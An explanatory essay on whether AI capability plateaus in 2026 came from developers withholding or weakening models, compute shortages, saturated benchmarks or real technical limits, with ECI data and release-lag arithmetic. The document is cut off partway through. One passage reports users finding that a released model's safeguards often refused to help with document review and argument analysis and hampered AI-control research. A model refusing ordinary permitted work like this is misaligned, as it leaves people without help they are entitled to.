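# Do access restrictions or technical limits explain apparent plateaus in frontier AI capability?

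## What is an apparent plateau, and do public measurements show one?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and most of what the public knows about the technology comes from the models they sell. When months pass without a better one, people tend to conclude that progress has slowed. It may have, but a gap in releases is not enough to show this, because the companies also choose what to sell and when. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic held back strong models for a time.

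An *apparent plateau* is a period in which the best model available to ordinary customers improves little or not at all on tests, whatever the cause. Whether 2026 contained one is open to dispute, because several public measures rose through the year.

### How a model reaches the public

Developers first pretrain a model by running an enormous amount of text and other data through a neural network and adjusting its parameters (the network's internal numbers) until it predicts the data well. Post-training then shapes what the pretrained model can do. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Within about a year, every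 major general-purpose model went through this kind of reinforcement learning, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

The developer's staff, and sometimes outside bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), then test the model for dangerous abilities and try to get round its safeguards. Finally, the developer releases the model to ordinary customers through an app or an API, which lets other software connect to it. The release lag is the time between the end of training and this release. Companies rarely say when a training run ended, so outsiders can see the launch date but have to guess how long the lag was.

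This section therefore distinguishes two frontiers. The internal frontier is the most capable model that any developer has trained, whether or not outsiders can use it. The public frontier is the most capable model that an ordinary customer can use at a given date. The two visibly differed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that partner organisations in Project Glasswing were already using the model to find and fix bugs while the public had no access.

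It is harder to say how far apart the two frontiers were. On 23 April OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to everyone and relied on safeguards to refuse dangerous requests. AISI rated it the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks, and Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) put it only slightly behind Mythos at carrying out a whole attack. So a company's decision to withhold a model doesn't show whether the model is far ahead of the market or only a few weeks ahead.

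### Five ways for the record to go flat

People usually suspect a technical limit, meaning a barrier in methods, data or computing power that stops or slows improvement in the models themselves. Good data may run out, or developers may run short of tasks that a grader can score. Pretraining may also have stalled while other sources of improvement have not. Bengio and colleagues pointed out in October 2025 that the year's gains had come largely without larger training runs, and took this as a sign that continued improvement was more likely than a plateau.

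A developer may also restrict access to a better model it has finished. It can delay the release, limit it to selected users (a gated release), or switch off some abilities in the version it sells. A government can impose the same restrictions.

A halt in training is easy to confuse with withholding a model, because both may come from the same worry about safety, but during a halt nobody inside the company has a better model either. Public results may not flatten immediately, because the company keeps releasing models it has already finished. The plateau then appears some months later.

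Serving a large model to millions of people takes many chips, so a company that is short of them may keep a finished model to itself, price it out of most customers' reach, or sell a smaller one. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 1,000 since the beginning of 2022, yet it describes a shortage. According to the essay, only five companies have been able to afford a cutting-edge model, and OpenAI and Anthropic set the pace. With so few companies, a lack of chips or caution at just one of them may be enough to make progress across the field appear to level off in public measurements.

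The test may also cause an apparent plateau. Once models answer nearly every question correctly, a better model can't score much higher.

| Cause | Internal frontier | Public frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical limit | Stops rising | Stops rising |
| Withheld models | Keeps rising | Stops rising |
| Halt in training | Stops rising | Stops rising after a delay |
| Shortage of capacity to serve customers | Keeps rising | Stops rising, or rises only at high prices |
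| Test without hard questions left | Keeps rising | Keeps rising, but the score does not |

Several of these can hold at once, and all of them produce the same flat line on a chart.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks, the tests used to measure AI models, tend to saturate within one to three years. No single benchmark can therefore track progress from GPT-4 to the present, so Epoch AI calculates the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from 41 benchmarks into one score per model.

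The method comes from school examinations. Item response theory lets examiners compare pupils who sat different papers, provided that enough pupils sat more than one. In the index each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. In the simplified form that *A benchmark is a sensor* gives, the expected score, between 0 and 1, is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope determines how sharply scores rise around that point. Epoch AI fits capabilities, difficulties and slopes jointly to the known results and uses Bayesian statistics to estimate margins of error. Hardly any benchmark may be informative about both GPT-4 and a model from 2026, but models released in between share benchmarks with earlier and later models, and these overlaps place GPT-4 and the 2026 model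 on the same scale.

Summarizing all of a model's abilities in one number is a drastic simplification, but there is a case for it because models that do well at one thing tend to do well at others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different fields. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These units are arbitrary, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. By Epoch AI's comparison, eight points is about the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI a little over eight months.

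The record follows the public frontier fairly closely, since nearly all the models in it are ones that outsiders can use. Mythos Preview never appears in the sequence of record-holders, which goes from GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 straight to GPT-5.5 Pro in April. These are some of the models that have held the top score, with Epoch AI's values:

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 126.2 |
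| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 |

The estimated rate of improvement depends a little on where the trend is split. Epoch AI estimates about 8 points a year up to April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, but warns that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain. When it splits the data at September 2024 instead, when reasoning models arrived, it finds a linear trend of 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a similar estimate, with a yearly gain about as large as the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, which is 12 points on the present scale. By calendar year, the best score did not change from GPT-4's release to the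 end of 2023, rose 16.5 points in 2024 and 12.4 in 2025, and had risen another 7.4 by 9 June 2026.

The top score rose by only 1.4 points between March 2023 and April 2024, the flattest stretch since GPT-4 and also the earliest. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* treats GPT-4 as an outlier that rival companies needed a year to match, and no model has led for nearly as long since. In autumn 2024, o1-mini scored about nine points above the April record, so the flat year did not reflect a lasting technical limit.

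Shorter pauses are normal. No model beat o1 for 104 days after its release in December 2024. In the 113 days between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August, the record rose by less than half a point, and GPT-5 then added 2.5. The record rose by 0.3 points over the next 103 days, until Gemini 3 Pro added nearly 3. These three pauses cover all but 16 days of an eleven-month period in which the record rose by ten points. Because the top score rises in steps, any given hundred days has a good chance of showing little or no gain.

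Summer 2026 looks similar. GPT-5.5 Pro reached 161.7 on 23 April and Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 on 9 June. No model had passed that by 2 August, although GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both came within 1.5 points. The top score rose 0.8 points in the hundred days after 23 April, whereas a rate of 14 points a year would have added nearly four.

A shortfall of three points is probably too small to mean anything by itself. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which is wider than the shortfall. Published scores also change later because each new batch of results requires refitting all of them, as Globaia explains beside its chart of the index. In one of Epoch AI's tables, with data to May 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro had 159.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 156.6. In the later table, GPT-5.5 Pro had risen by more than two points and Gemini 3.1 Pro had fallen by two, with no change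 to either model that would explain it.

The record also depends heavily on OpenAI, which made ten of the thirteen models that set it between September 2024 and June 2026. A slow summer at OpenAI can therefore look like a slowdown across the field.

### When the measuring instrument runs out

The formula for the index also shows how benchmark scores can level off while models keep improving. An advance that lifts a model from 50% to 60% on a benchmark would lift one that starts at 95% only to 96.6%, and one that starts at 99% only to 99.3%. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes this as a window of sensitivity, whose position depends on the benchmark's difficulty and whose width depends on its slope. Outside that window, real improvement can't be distinguished from random variation in scores. A steep slope makes a benchmark very informative for a short time. Epoch AI draws the same curves and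 notes that the steep ones point to quick saturation.

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that tests how efficiently a system learns new skills. No successor can improve on that score by more than a tenth of a point. But Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the score came from a particular harness, the software that surrounds a model and passes it the task. On the benchmark's neutral harness, the same model scored 62.7%, which leaves more than a third of the test's range for improvement.

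METR, which evaluates AI models, measures something closer to real work. It times skilled people on software tasks, has a model try the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's success rate against the human time. The *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model needs. Bengio and colleagues cite a rise in the best systems' time horizon from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025.

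Fitting such a curve requires tasks that the model fails. If a model passes most of the longest tasks in the collection, the crossing point falls at lengths where METR has timed few tasks, and the estimate becomes guesswork. *Models are plateauing, Capabilities are becoming a commodity* (Toppin, 2026) quotes METR's statement that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A chart of horizons may therefore level off or fluctuate in that range, regardless of how the models' capabilities are changing. The horizon at 80% success is shorter, so it stays further below this limit. For Mythos Preview it was about three hours, according to technology writer Ramez Naam's September 2026 essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*

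For newer models, people have begun to calculate the horizon from the ECI, using the rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling. Naam uses this to estimate horizons of about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and eleven for GPT-6 Astra, both at 80% success. Because these figures are derived from the ECI rather than measured, they share its errors and can't be used to check it. They do imply a rough ECI score for Astra, however. Going from four hours to eleven takes about one and a half doublings, or seven points, which would put Astra near 168. That estimate is loose because it relies on rounded numbers, but such a score would more than make up the summer's shortfall.

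A test can also change while the models stay the same. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models on its own index, revised that index in early September 2026. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 4 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. By 9 September, after the revision, it reported a gain of 6 points. That two-point difference has nothing to do with the models, so a two-point pause on the index is weak evidence of a plateau.

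### The case that progress did flatten

Toppin's May 2026 article lists the plateauing of frontier capabilities among the things that can be said with more certainty. It then narrows the claim, saying that the improvements are real but diminishing relative to the investment behind them. As a claim about how good the models were, this fits poorly with the ECI record, which had just risen 6.6 points between 11 December 2025 and 23 April 2026, a pace of 18 points a year.

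The plateau claim is better supported as a claim about the cost of progress. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, summarizes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that progress has accelerated and that each unit of it has cost more than the one before. Rising costs could well produce a plateau eventually, when nobody will pay for the next step. But as long as the funding continues, the models keep improving and customers see no plateau.

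On 19 August 2026, the technology columnist M.G. Siegler (2026) described the frontier as "sort of paused" in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, but he barely mentioned a technical limit as an explanation. Anthropic and OpenAI had held models back or were still doing so, and OpenAI had said that it was pausing development of some models. Siegler also reported cynics' suspicions that the companies wanted to shut out competitors or slow their spending before selling shares to the public. Other possible explanations were that the companies had run out of computing capacity, or that they disliked what they were seeing and feared they would soon be unable to control it.

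The ECI also shows the flatness that Siegler describes, at least up to early August, but it does not test his explanations. A technical limit is an unlikely explanation for those weeks, because some of the summer's most striking work came from models that customers could not use. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes a new result on the Riemann zeta function that Anthropic reported in August from an unreleased version of Claude. It also describes a proof, still under independent review, concerning the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which OpenAI announced on 8 September from an internal model.

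The pause on the market ended about two weeks after the column. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and it tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 for first place on the revised index, at 53. In October Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which topped another new version of the index. The newsletter thezvi pointed out in *AI #192* that nobody outside Google could use the model yet, so its score on a public leaderboard was a measure of the internal frontier.

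In mid-November Claude Fable 5.2 passed Carbon with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. That score can't be compared directly with Astra's 53, because the index changed versions in between. The rankings are still comparable, and newer models kept taking the lead.

OpenAI followed in November with GPT-6.2 Astra. The main source for comparisons with GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI itself. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that the new model scores 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, and 9 percentage points higher on a test of scientific work, each at less than a third of the cost. In early December, one user, thezvi, wrote in *AI #197* that it was the latest frontier model and was intelligent, but had become less useful in many ways. thezvi continued to use Claude Opus 5.5 for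 most things. A model can improve on benchmarks and still disappoint a user, and some of the talk of plateaus may come from that gap.

The strongest evidence of a plateau comes from inside OpenAI. In September 2026 the company published a chart of how often its models completed real research tasks with and without human help, grouped by how long a person would need for each task. Naam read from the chart that the models succeeded without intervention only 86% of the time even on tasks of under 15 minutes. Naam also found that the task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time was about 15 minutes for January to July as a whole, and that July was close to that average. The ECI rule of thumb, applied to benchmarks, put the task length for GPT-5.6 Sol at four hours, sixteen times as long.

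The low level and the lack of growth need separate explanations. The low level is partly due to how people measured the time. METR's figures are based on generally skilled programmers, and Naam concedes in a November 2026 follow-up that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. Researchers also hand over tasks that are ambiguous or impossible, and the models' tools sometimes break. After adjusting for both in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam still got only 16 minutes for OpenAI, compared with about nine for similar tasks at Google.

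None of that explains why the figure didn't grow. A more promising objection is that researchers give better models harder work. Tasks that take a person ten minutes may have been harder in July than in January, and the success rate would then stay flat even as the models improved. OpenAI's chart sorts tasks only by length, so it can't confirm this or rule it out.

The period is also short for detecting a plateau. If ECI rises 14 points a year and horizons double every five points, horizons should double roughly every four months. On that trend, July's horizon would have been about 1.6 times the seven-month average, or 24 minutes instead of 15. Ideally the data would show a difference of that size, but it is much smaller than the gap between 15 minutes and four hours.

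In November OpenAI published an update with a revised method and a longer series. Based on this update, Naam no longer describes the trend as flat. The 80% horizon grew between June and October, but much more slowly than the forecasts and the benchmark extrapolations implied. He also grants that ECI scores have risen steadily for years. He disputes the prediction that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed, but still expects progress that is very fast by the standards of almost any other technology.

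His reading still bears on whether the companies are hiding their progress. OpenAI's researchers can use its models before they are released, so if those models did stop getting more reliable at research for half a year, access restrictions can't be the reason. However, METR's investigation of Anthropic, which used unpublished company data, found that progress there had sped up since late 2025. Outsiders have no good way to check this finding because, as Naam complains, Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence.

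## How could release decisions produce a plateau?

Suppose the models inside AI companies keep improving while the models on sale do not. Release decisions can produce that result only if all of the following hold:

1. Only a few developers can build frontier models.
2. Those developers can keep a finished model back.
3. They do so at about the same time.
4. No other developer releases something as good.
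5. Observers judge progress by the models that developers release.

It is fairly easy to show that few companies lead and that they can delay a release, but much harder to show that they would all delay at once, or that nobody would overtake them if they did.

### Few developers, and their power to wait

So few companies can afford to build a cutting-edge model that the first premise looks safe. The best objection is that their lead is small. Shayne Longpre, a PhD candidate at MIT who studies AI policy, told Fast Company Middle East that the gap between the best closed models and open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download, is shrinking drastically. *How far behind are open models* compares the two groups on 17 benchmarks and finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and has grown since. The measured trend should probably count for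 more than Longpre's impression, but either way the gap is only months.

The count of leading developers may also be too low, since it covers only those whose models outsiders have seen. *Under the Radar*, a paper from the advocacy think tank America First Policy Institute, points out that the US government has no insight into OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, because the company has never released a model. But a company that releases no models can't advance the public frontier, so it weakens the argument only once it starts selling them.

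There is good evidence that developers can hold models back. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that had reached gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reported that customers would not get it for months. Developers also choose where to sell. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, an analysis of 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, notes that companies have sometimes launched late in those markets or not at all. The best model available to a customer in Paris may therefore be less capable than the best one available in New York.

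However, some unreleased models are still being prepared for launch rather than withheld. The America First Policy Institute describes weeks of work between training and launch, during which engineers teach the model to refuse harmful requests, make it cheaper to run and improve it on important tasks. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it four months later. Some of that time presumably went to ordinary product work.

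*Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from late June 2026, suggests that the Mythos generation of models could be the last that developers deploy widely. A commenter raised the harder, financial objection by asking how AI companies would keep their revenue growing exponentially without releasing better models. The author replied that existing models could still spread to more customers, that companies could give investors private demonstrations, and that a government might provide funding. The author also put the chance of the scenario at only about 10%.

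Researchers inside and outside the companies take the possibility of withholding more seriously for models that can do AI research. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep such models internal, and only 20% expected a public release. Participants also named pressures against secrecy, including the need to earn money, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting. These are guesses by a small group about future models, so they are weak evidence of what companies were doing in 2026.

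One participant described a way around the revenue problem. A company could train a large model, never sell it, and use its outputs to train cheaper models that it does sell. This would protect the company's income, but if the cheaper models kept improving, the public frontier would keep rising and there would be no plateau. To produce one, the company would have to hold back enough capability to make public progress level off while still selling enough to pay for the next model, which is harder than just keeping a model secret.

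### When does a delay flatten the curve?

A release delay alone is not enough to produce a plateau. The simple arithmetic below illustrates why, and it does not come from a published study.

Let C(t) be the capability of the internal frontier at time t. Let L(t) be the lag, meaning the time since the best public model finished training. If that model was the best in existence when its training ended, the public frontier V(t) is the internal frontier as it stood L(t) ago:

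V(t) = C(t − L(t))

The slope of the public frontier follows from the chain rule, with a prime marking a rate of change:

V′(t) = C′(t − L(t)) × (1 − L′(t))

C′ is the speed of internal progress when the public model finished training. L′ is the number of months by which the lag grows each month. If the lag is constant, L′ is zero and the public frontier rises as fast as the internal one did, only later. For example, if internal progress is 15 points a year, a steady two-month lag keeps customers 2.5 points behind the internal frontier, but they still see 15 points of improvement every year.

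The curve flattens only while the lag is growing. Take the same internal rate and let the lag grow from two months to eight over one year. At the start, customers have the internal frontier of two months earlier. At the end, they have the one from month four. They have received six months of progress in twelve months, or 7.5 points. Other changes in the lag, with the same internal progress of 15 points a year, would give:

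| Lag at start of year | Lag at end of year | Growth in lag per month | Visible gain over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months | 0 | 15 points |
| 2 months | 5 months | 0.25 months | 11.25 points |
| 2 months | 8 months | 0.5 months | 7.5 points |
| 2 months | 14 months | 1 month | 0 points |
| 8 months | 2 months | −0.5 months | 22.5 points |

A complete plateau requires the lag to grow by a month every month. If the lag grows faster than that, the public frontier falls. This happened briefly in June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from all users after a US export order. Charts of record scores don't show such a fall because they plot the highest score so far.

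Developers release models one at a time, so the lag follows a sawtooth pattern. Between launches, the best public model ages and the lag grows by a month every month, then falls when a better model launches. If developers are flattening the curve by withholding models, the lag at launch should get longer from one model to the next.

The available estimates of the lag are rough, and nearly all give its length at only one moment. America First Policy Institute puts the best undisclosed models about two months ahead of the public frontier in early 2026 but doesn't show where the figure comes from. *Model access for third-parties* guesses three to six months. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* guesses that private information from an AI company is worth about as much as semi-public information from 2.5 months in the future. None of these numbers implies a plateau, since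 a constant lag of any length doesn't change the rate of public progress. Even if the lag had grown from two months to six within a year, customers would still have gained 10 points that year instead of 15.

The same reasoning applies to government review. In June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme that lets the government test a powerful model for up to 30 days before its developer gives it to other trusted partners. If this added a full month to every release, customers would lose about 1.25 points once, while the lag lengthened, and progress would then continue at its former rate. To keep the curve flat for a year, governments would have to add another month of review every month. *Model access for third-parties* predicts that lags will grow as governments become more involved in release decisions and models need more vetting, but its forecast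 includes nothing close to that pace.

If internal progress speeds up, a constant lag leaves outsiders further behind in capability even though their own models improve faster than before. A widening gap between insiders and outsiders is therefore not evidence of a plateau, though people often treat it as such. The forum post gives an example from a forecasting model. In June 2028, the best internal models would speed up software research by a factor of 2.8, while outsiders with models three months older would get a factor of about 2. By February 2029, the factors would be 84 and 9. The forecast is highly speculative, but in it outsiders fall drastically behind while the speedup from their own tools grows more than fourfold.

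A growing lag could also hide an acceleration without producing a plateau. If the rate of internal progress doubled while the lag grew by half a month every month, the public frontier would keep rising at its old rate.

### Would the leading developers all wait?

With several developers in the market, the public frontier is the best model that any of them has released:

V(t) = the highest value of Cᵢ(t − Lᵢ(t)) across all developers i

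Cᵢ and Lᵢ are the capability and the lag of one developer. If Anthropic stops releasing models, its last one stays on sale but remains the public frontier only until a rival releases a better one. In early August 2026, the nearest rival model was within 1.5 ECI points of Anthropic's Fable 5. A rival improving by 15 points a year would close that gap in about five weeks. It may well take longer because releases come in steps, but one company's caution can't account for a long plateau when its competitors are that close.

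The leaders would therefore have to hold back together, though not necessarily by agreement. A government order, security scare or chip shortage could delay all of them, and so could shared procedures. aicentral argues in *The “Safety” Cartel* that the joint evaluations and common capability thresholds used by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind shape which models reach the market and when. A company that helps to set a threshold gains some influence over when a competitor's model can pass it. It could use that influence to hold up a rival, although this doesn't establish that any company has done so.

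The strongest reason to doubt joint restraint is that every participant gains by abandoning it. Whoever releases first takes the lead, and the longer the others have waited, the bigger the lead. Leading AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. An agreement could relieve that pressure, but US competition law makes one legally risky.

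Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by a law firm, warns that competitors who promise to slow AI development could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge many collaborations by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, but a "naked" agreement between competitors to restrict output is illegal whatever its effects. A promise to slow development could fall into that class, and the firm thinks a safety justification would be unlikely to save it. A court would view a promise to invest jointly in safety research very differently if each company still set its own timetable, but such a promise would also do much less to produce a plateau.

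Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini have sued, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They allege that the four companies agreed to slow down after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this on 12 September 2026 and his rivals endorsed the idea the same day. The plaintiffs say the agreement reduces the value of what they pay for. These are allegations, and public statements of support are much less specific than a schedule for withholding particular models. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all announced stronger models in the following two months.

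Amodei proposed slowing development itself, including by limiting the computing power used for training, so even proof of an agreement would not show that the companies were withholding a growing stock of better models.

### How long could a joint plateau last?

Suppose the leaders all stop releasing models on the same day. The public frontier then stays flat until an independent follower reaches the level of their last release. If the follower is four months behind that release and improves along the same path, the plateau lasts four months. After that, the public frontier rises again at the follower's pace. In the year after the leaders stop, customers would see eight months of progress, or 10 points if the pace is 15 points a year.

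Competition from a follower limits how far the public frontier can lag behind the internal one. If the public frontier is two months behind when the leaders stop releasing models, and the follower is four months behind the public frontier, the leaders can increase the lag to six months by waiting. After that, the follower will have caught up with the public frontier, and customers will buy its model. A permanent plateau would require the lag to keep growing by a month every month, so withholding can produce only a temporary one unless the follower stops as well.

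Epoch AI measures a lag of roughly four months for the best open-weight models since January 2026, and an average gap of 8 ECI points. At 15 points a year, a follower would need 6.4 months to gain 8 points. This is longer than the lag because the lag measures how long ago the leaders had the follower's present score, whereas the time to catch up depends on how fast the follower improves from now on. If the leaders gained those 8 points unusually quickly, a follower improving at the average rate will take longer.

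The estimated lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models* puts it at 4–6 months on public benchmarks and 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. If the private tests are more accurate, a joint plateau could last most of a year. A follower that needed ten months to catch up would add only 2.5 points to the public frontier over twelve months.

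All of this assumes that the follower is independent, but some followers may rely on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Google has complained about the practice, and Fast Company Middle East reports that one actor allegedly sent Google's Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts to extract its methods of reasoning. A follower that depends on distillation can learn from the leaders' last public model but not from one that only the company can use, so its progress may slow just as it catches up with the public model. Withholding would then delay the follower as well as the customers, and the calculation above would underestimate the length of the plateau.

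Followers can also run short of chips or decide to restrict their own models. But a follower need not be an open-weight developer. One well-funded company that stays out of the joint restraint would be enough to end the plateau, and it might start much less than four months behind the frontier.

### What can outsiders see?

The argument also depends on observers judging progress by released models alone. Customers mostly do, and most public charts cover only those models. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI had published no official score for the restricted Mythos Preview. Outside estimates put Mythos on the existing trend, but on Anthropic's own version of the index, it represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's version gives more weight to coding and multi-step tasks. The choice of benchmarks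 may therefore explain as much of the disagreement as the restriction on access does.

A later comparison tests the effect of adding unreleased models more directly. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 reported that the company's progress was running at 1.7 times the earlier rate. METR's November 2026 investigation put the figure at 1.9, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that it had included newer models not yet on sale. The estimate rose, as expected, but METR's 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 easily includes the earlier figure. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* draws a stronger contrast, arguing that someone looking only at public models could still claim that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise not changed, but that the internal models make this claim hard to defend.

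Release decisions probably mislead people who read leaderboards more than they mislead specialists, because outsiders learn a good deal about models they can't use. Companies announce mathematical results from these models, publish their test scores, let selected partners try them and sometimes invite investigators in. An attentive observer could notice that publicly available models had stopped improving while companies kept reporting progress on unreleased ones. But outsiders can't check most of these reports, so specialists have to decide how far to trust the companies' own accounts. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders struggle to gauge the rate of progress because most research happens inside the leading companies.

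### Hiding, weakening and slowing

Access restrictions can lower the public frontier by withholding a model, weakening the version on sale, or slowing work on its successor. Of these, only slowing work on the successor also directly holds back the internal frontier.

Withholding a finished model lengthens the lag L but does not change C. The company's staff still have the model and can finish its successor on schedule.

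Weakening works through safeguards. America First Policy Institute describes Fable 5 as a version of Mythos 5 with reduced capabilities in cybersecurity, biology, AI research and some other areas. If S(t) is the number of points that safeguards take off the public version, then

V(t) = C(t − L(t)) − S(t)

and the slope of the public frontier falls by S′, the rate at which this loss grows. As with the lag, a fixed loss lowers the curve once and doesn't flatten it. To cancel internal progress of 15 points a year, safeguards would have to cost customers another 15 points every year. That seems implausible for a broad index, since refusals are concentrated in a few fields and most benchmark questions lie outside them.

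Within those fields the loss can be severe. *Model access for third-parties* suggested that safeguards would not matter much and reported no complaints from safety researchers, but several commenters then described problems. One said that cyber safeguards had become a huge problem for research on controlling AI systems. Another, who works on strategy at the research organisation Forethought, had used Fable for about five days and found that it often refused to help review documents and think through arguments. For people like these, a new model can be no better than the old one even though its general score is higher.

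A company's own staff may not face the same refusals as its customers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests, while calling the point speculative, that developers could run internal systems with fewer safety constraints than the ones they sell. If so, the capability of internal systems could keep rising even when the company weakens the public version, just as it could when the company withholds a model.

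Only slowing reduces C′, the rate of internal progress. A company that withholds a model earns nothing from selling it, so it may buy fewer chips for its next training run. The company also doesn't learn about the mistakes that millions of users would have found, and outside researchers can't study the model to discover weaknesses or better methods. If these losses cut internal progress from 15 points a year to 12 while the lag was still growing by half a month each month, the public frontier would rise by only 6 points a year once the slower models reached customers.

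There is little evidence of how large these losses are. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that companies often make meaningful improvements when public scrutiny exposes a problem, and that purely internal use removes this pressure. But the paper is about accountability, and fixing a problem the public has noticed does not necessarily make the next model more capable.

Withholding a model may even speed up a company's internal progress. Chips that would have served customers can run experiments instead, and a company that keeps a strong research assistant to itself denies that help to its rivals. AI Frontiers gives an early example, an internal coding assistant that Google trained on its proprietary data. The benefit depends largely on whether the company uses the withheld model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) distinguishes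 models that are merely unreleased from those that a laboratory uses for sensitive tasks such as AI research and generating training data. Using a model this way may speed up research enough to offset some of the lost revenue, but a company that leaves it idle only loses sales.

If the losses outweighed these gains by enough, the internal frontier would also flatten, and the public frontier would follow, as it does after a halt in training. Developers would then have no better model to reveal, even though the slowdown began with decisions about access rather than a technical limit.

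## What observations would separate withheld models from technical limits?

When the public frontier plateaus, outsiders can't inspect the internal frontier to find out why. Other observations can help only if they are more likely under one explanation than the other. In the table below, withholding means that at least one leading developer finished better models during the plateau and kept them from customers.

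| Observation | If developers are withholding better models | If developers have hit a technical limit |
|---|---|---|
| Internal test scores | Rise above the public record | Stay near the public record |
| Pretraining loss (average error in predicting text) | Keeps falling on trend as developers add computing power | Falls less than the trend predicts, if the limit lies in pretraining |
| Training dates against release dates | Better models finish training during the flat months and wait unusually long | No better model finishes training until shortly before releases resume |
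| Size of the jump when releases resume | Large, unless developers release their stock in stages | About one ordinary step, unless a breakthrough ended the limit |
| Leading rivals | Stall at different levels, unless one rule holds them all back | Stall near the same level, if they use similar methods and data |
| Followers | Reach the leaders' last public level and pass it | Slow down and stop near that level |
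| Countries with different restrictions | See different frontiers, with progress continuing where restrictions are lighter | See progress stop at about the same level |

### Evidence from inside the companies

Internal test scores are the most direct evidence if the company tests its internal and public models in the same way. Otherwise, a change of harness, like the one that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, could create a large gap between internal and public results even if the internal model is no better. Extra computing power can have a similar effect. thezvi quotes Peter Wildeford's claim that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users. The figure looks like a rough impression, but if it is anywhere near right, insiders can get results that customers can't, even from a public model.

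Test scores for withheld models may not exist. Developers usually publish test results when they release a model, but *AI Behind Closed Doors* found it unclear whether they assess their internal systems the same way.

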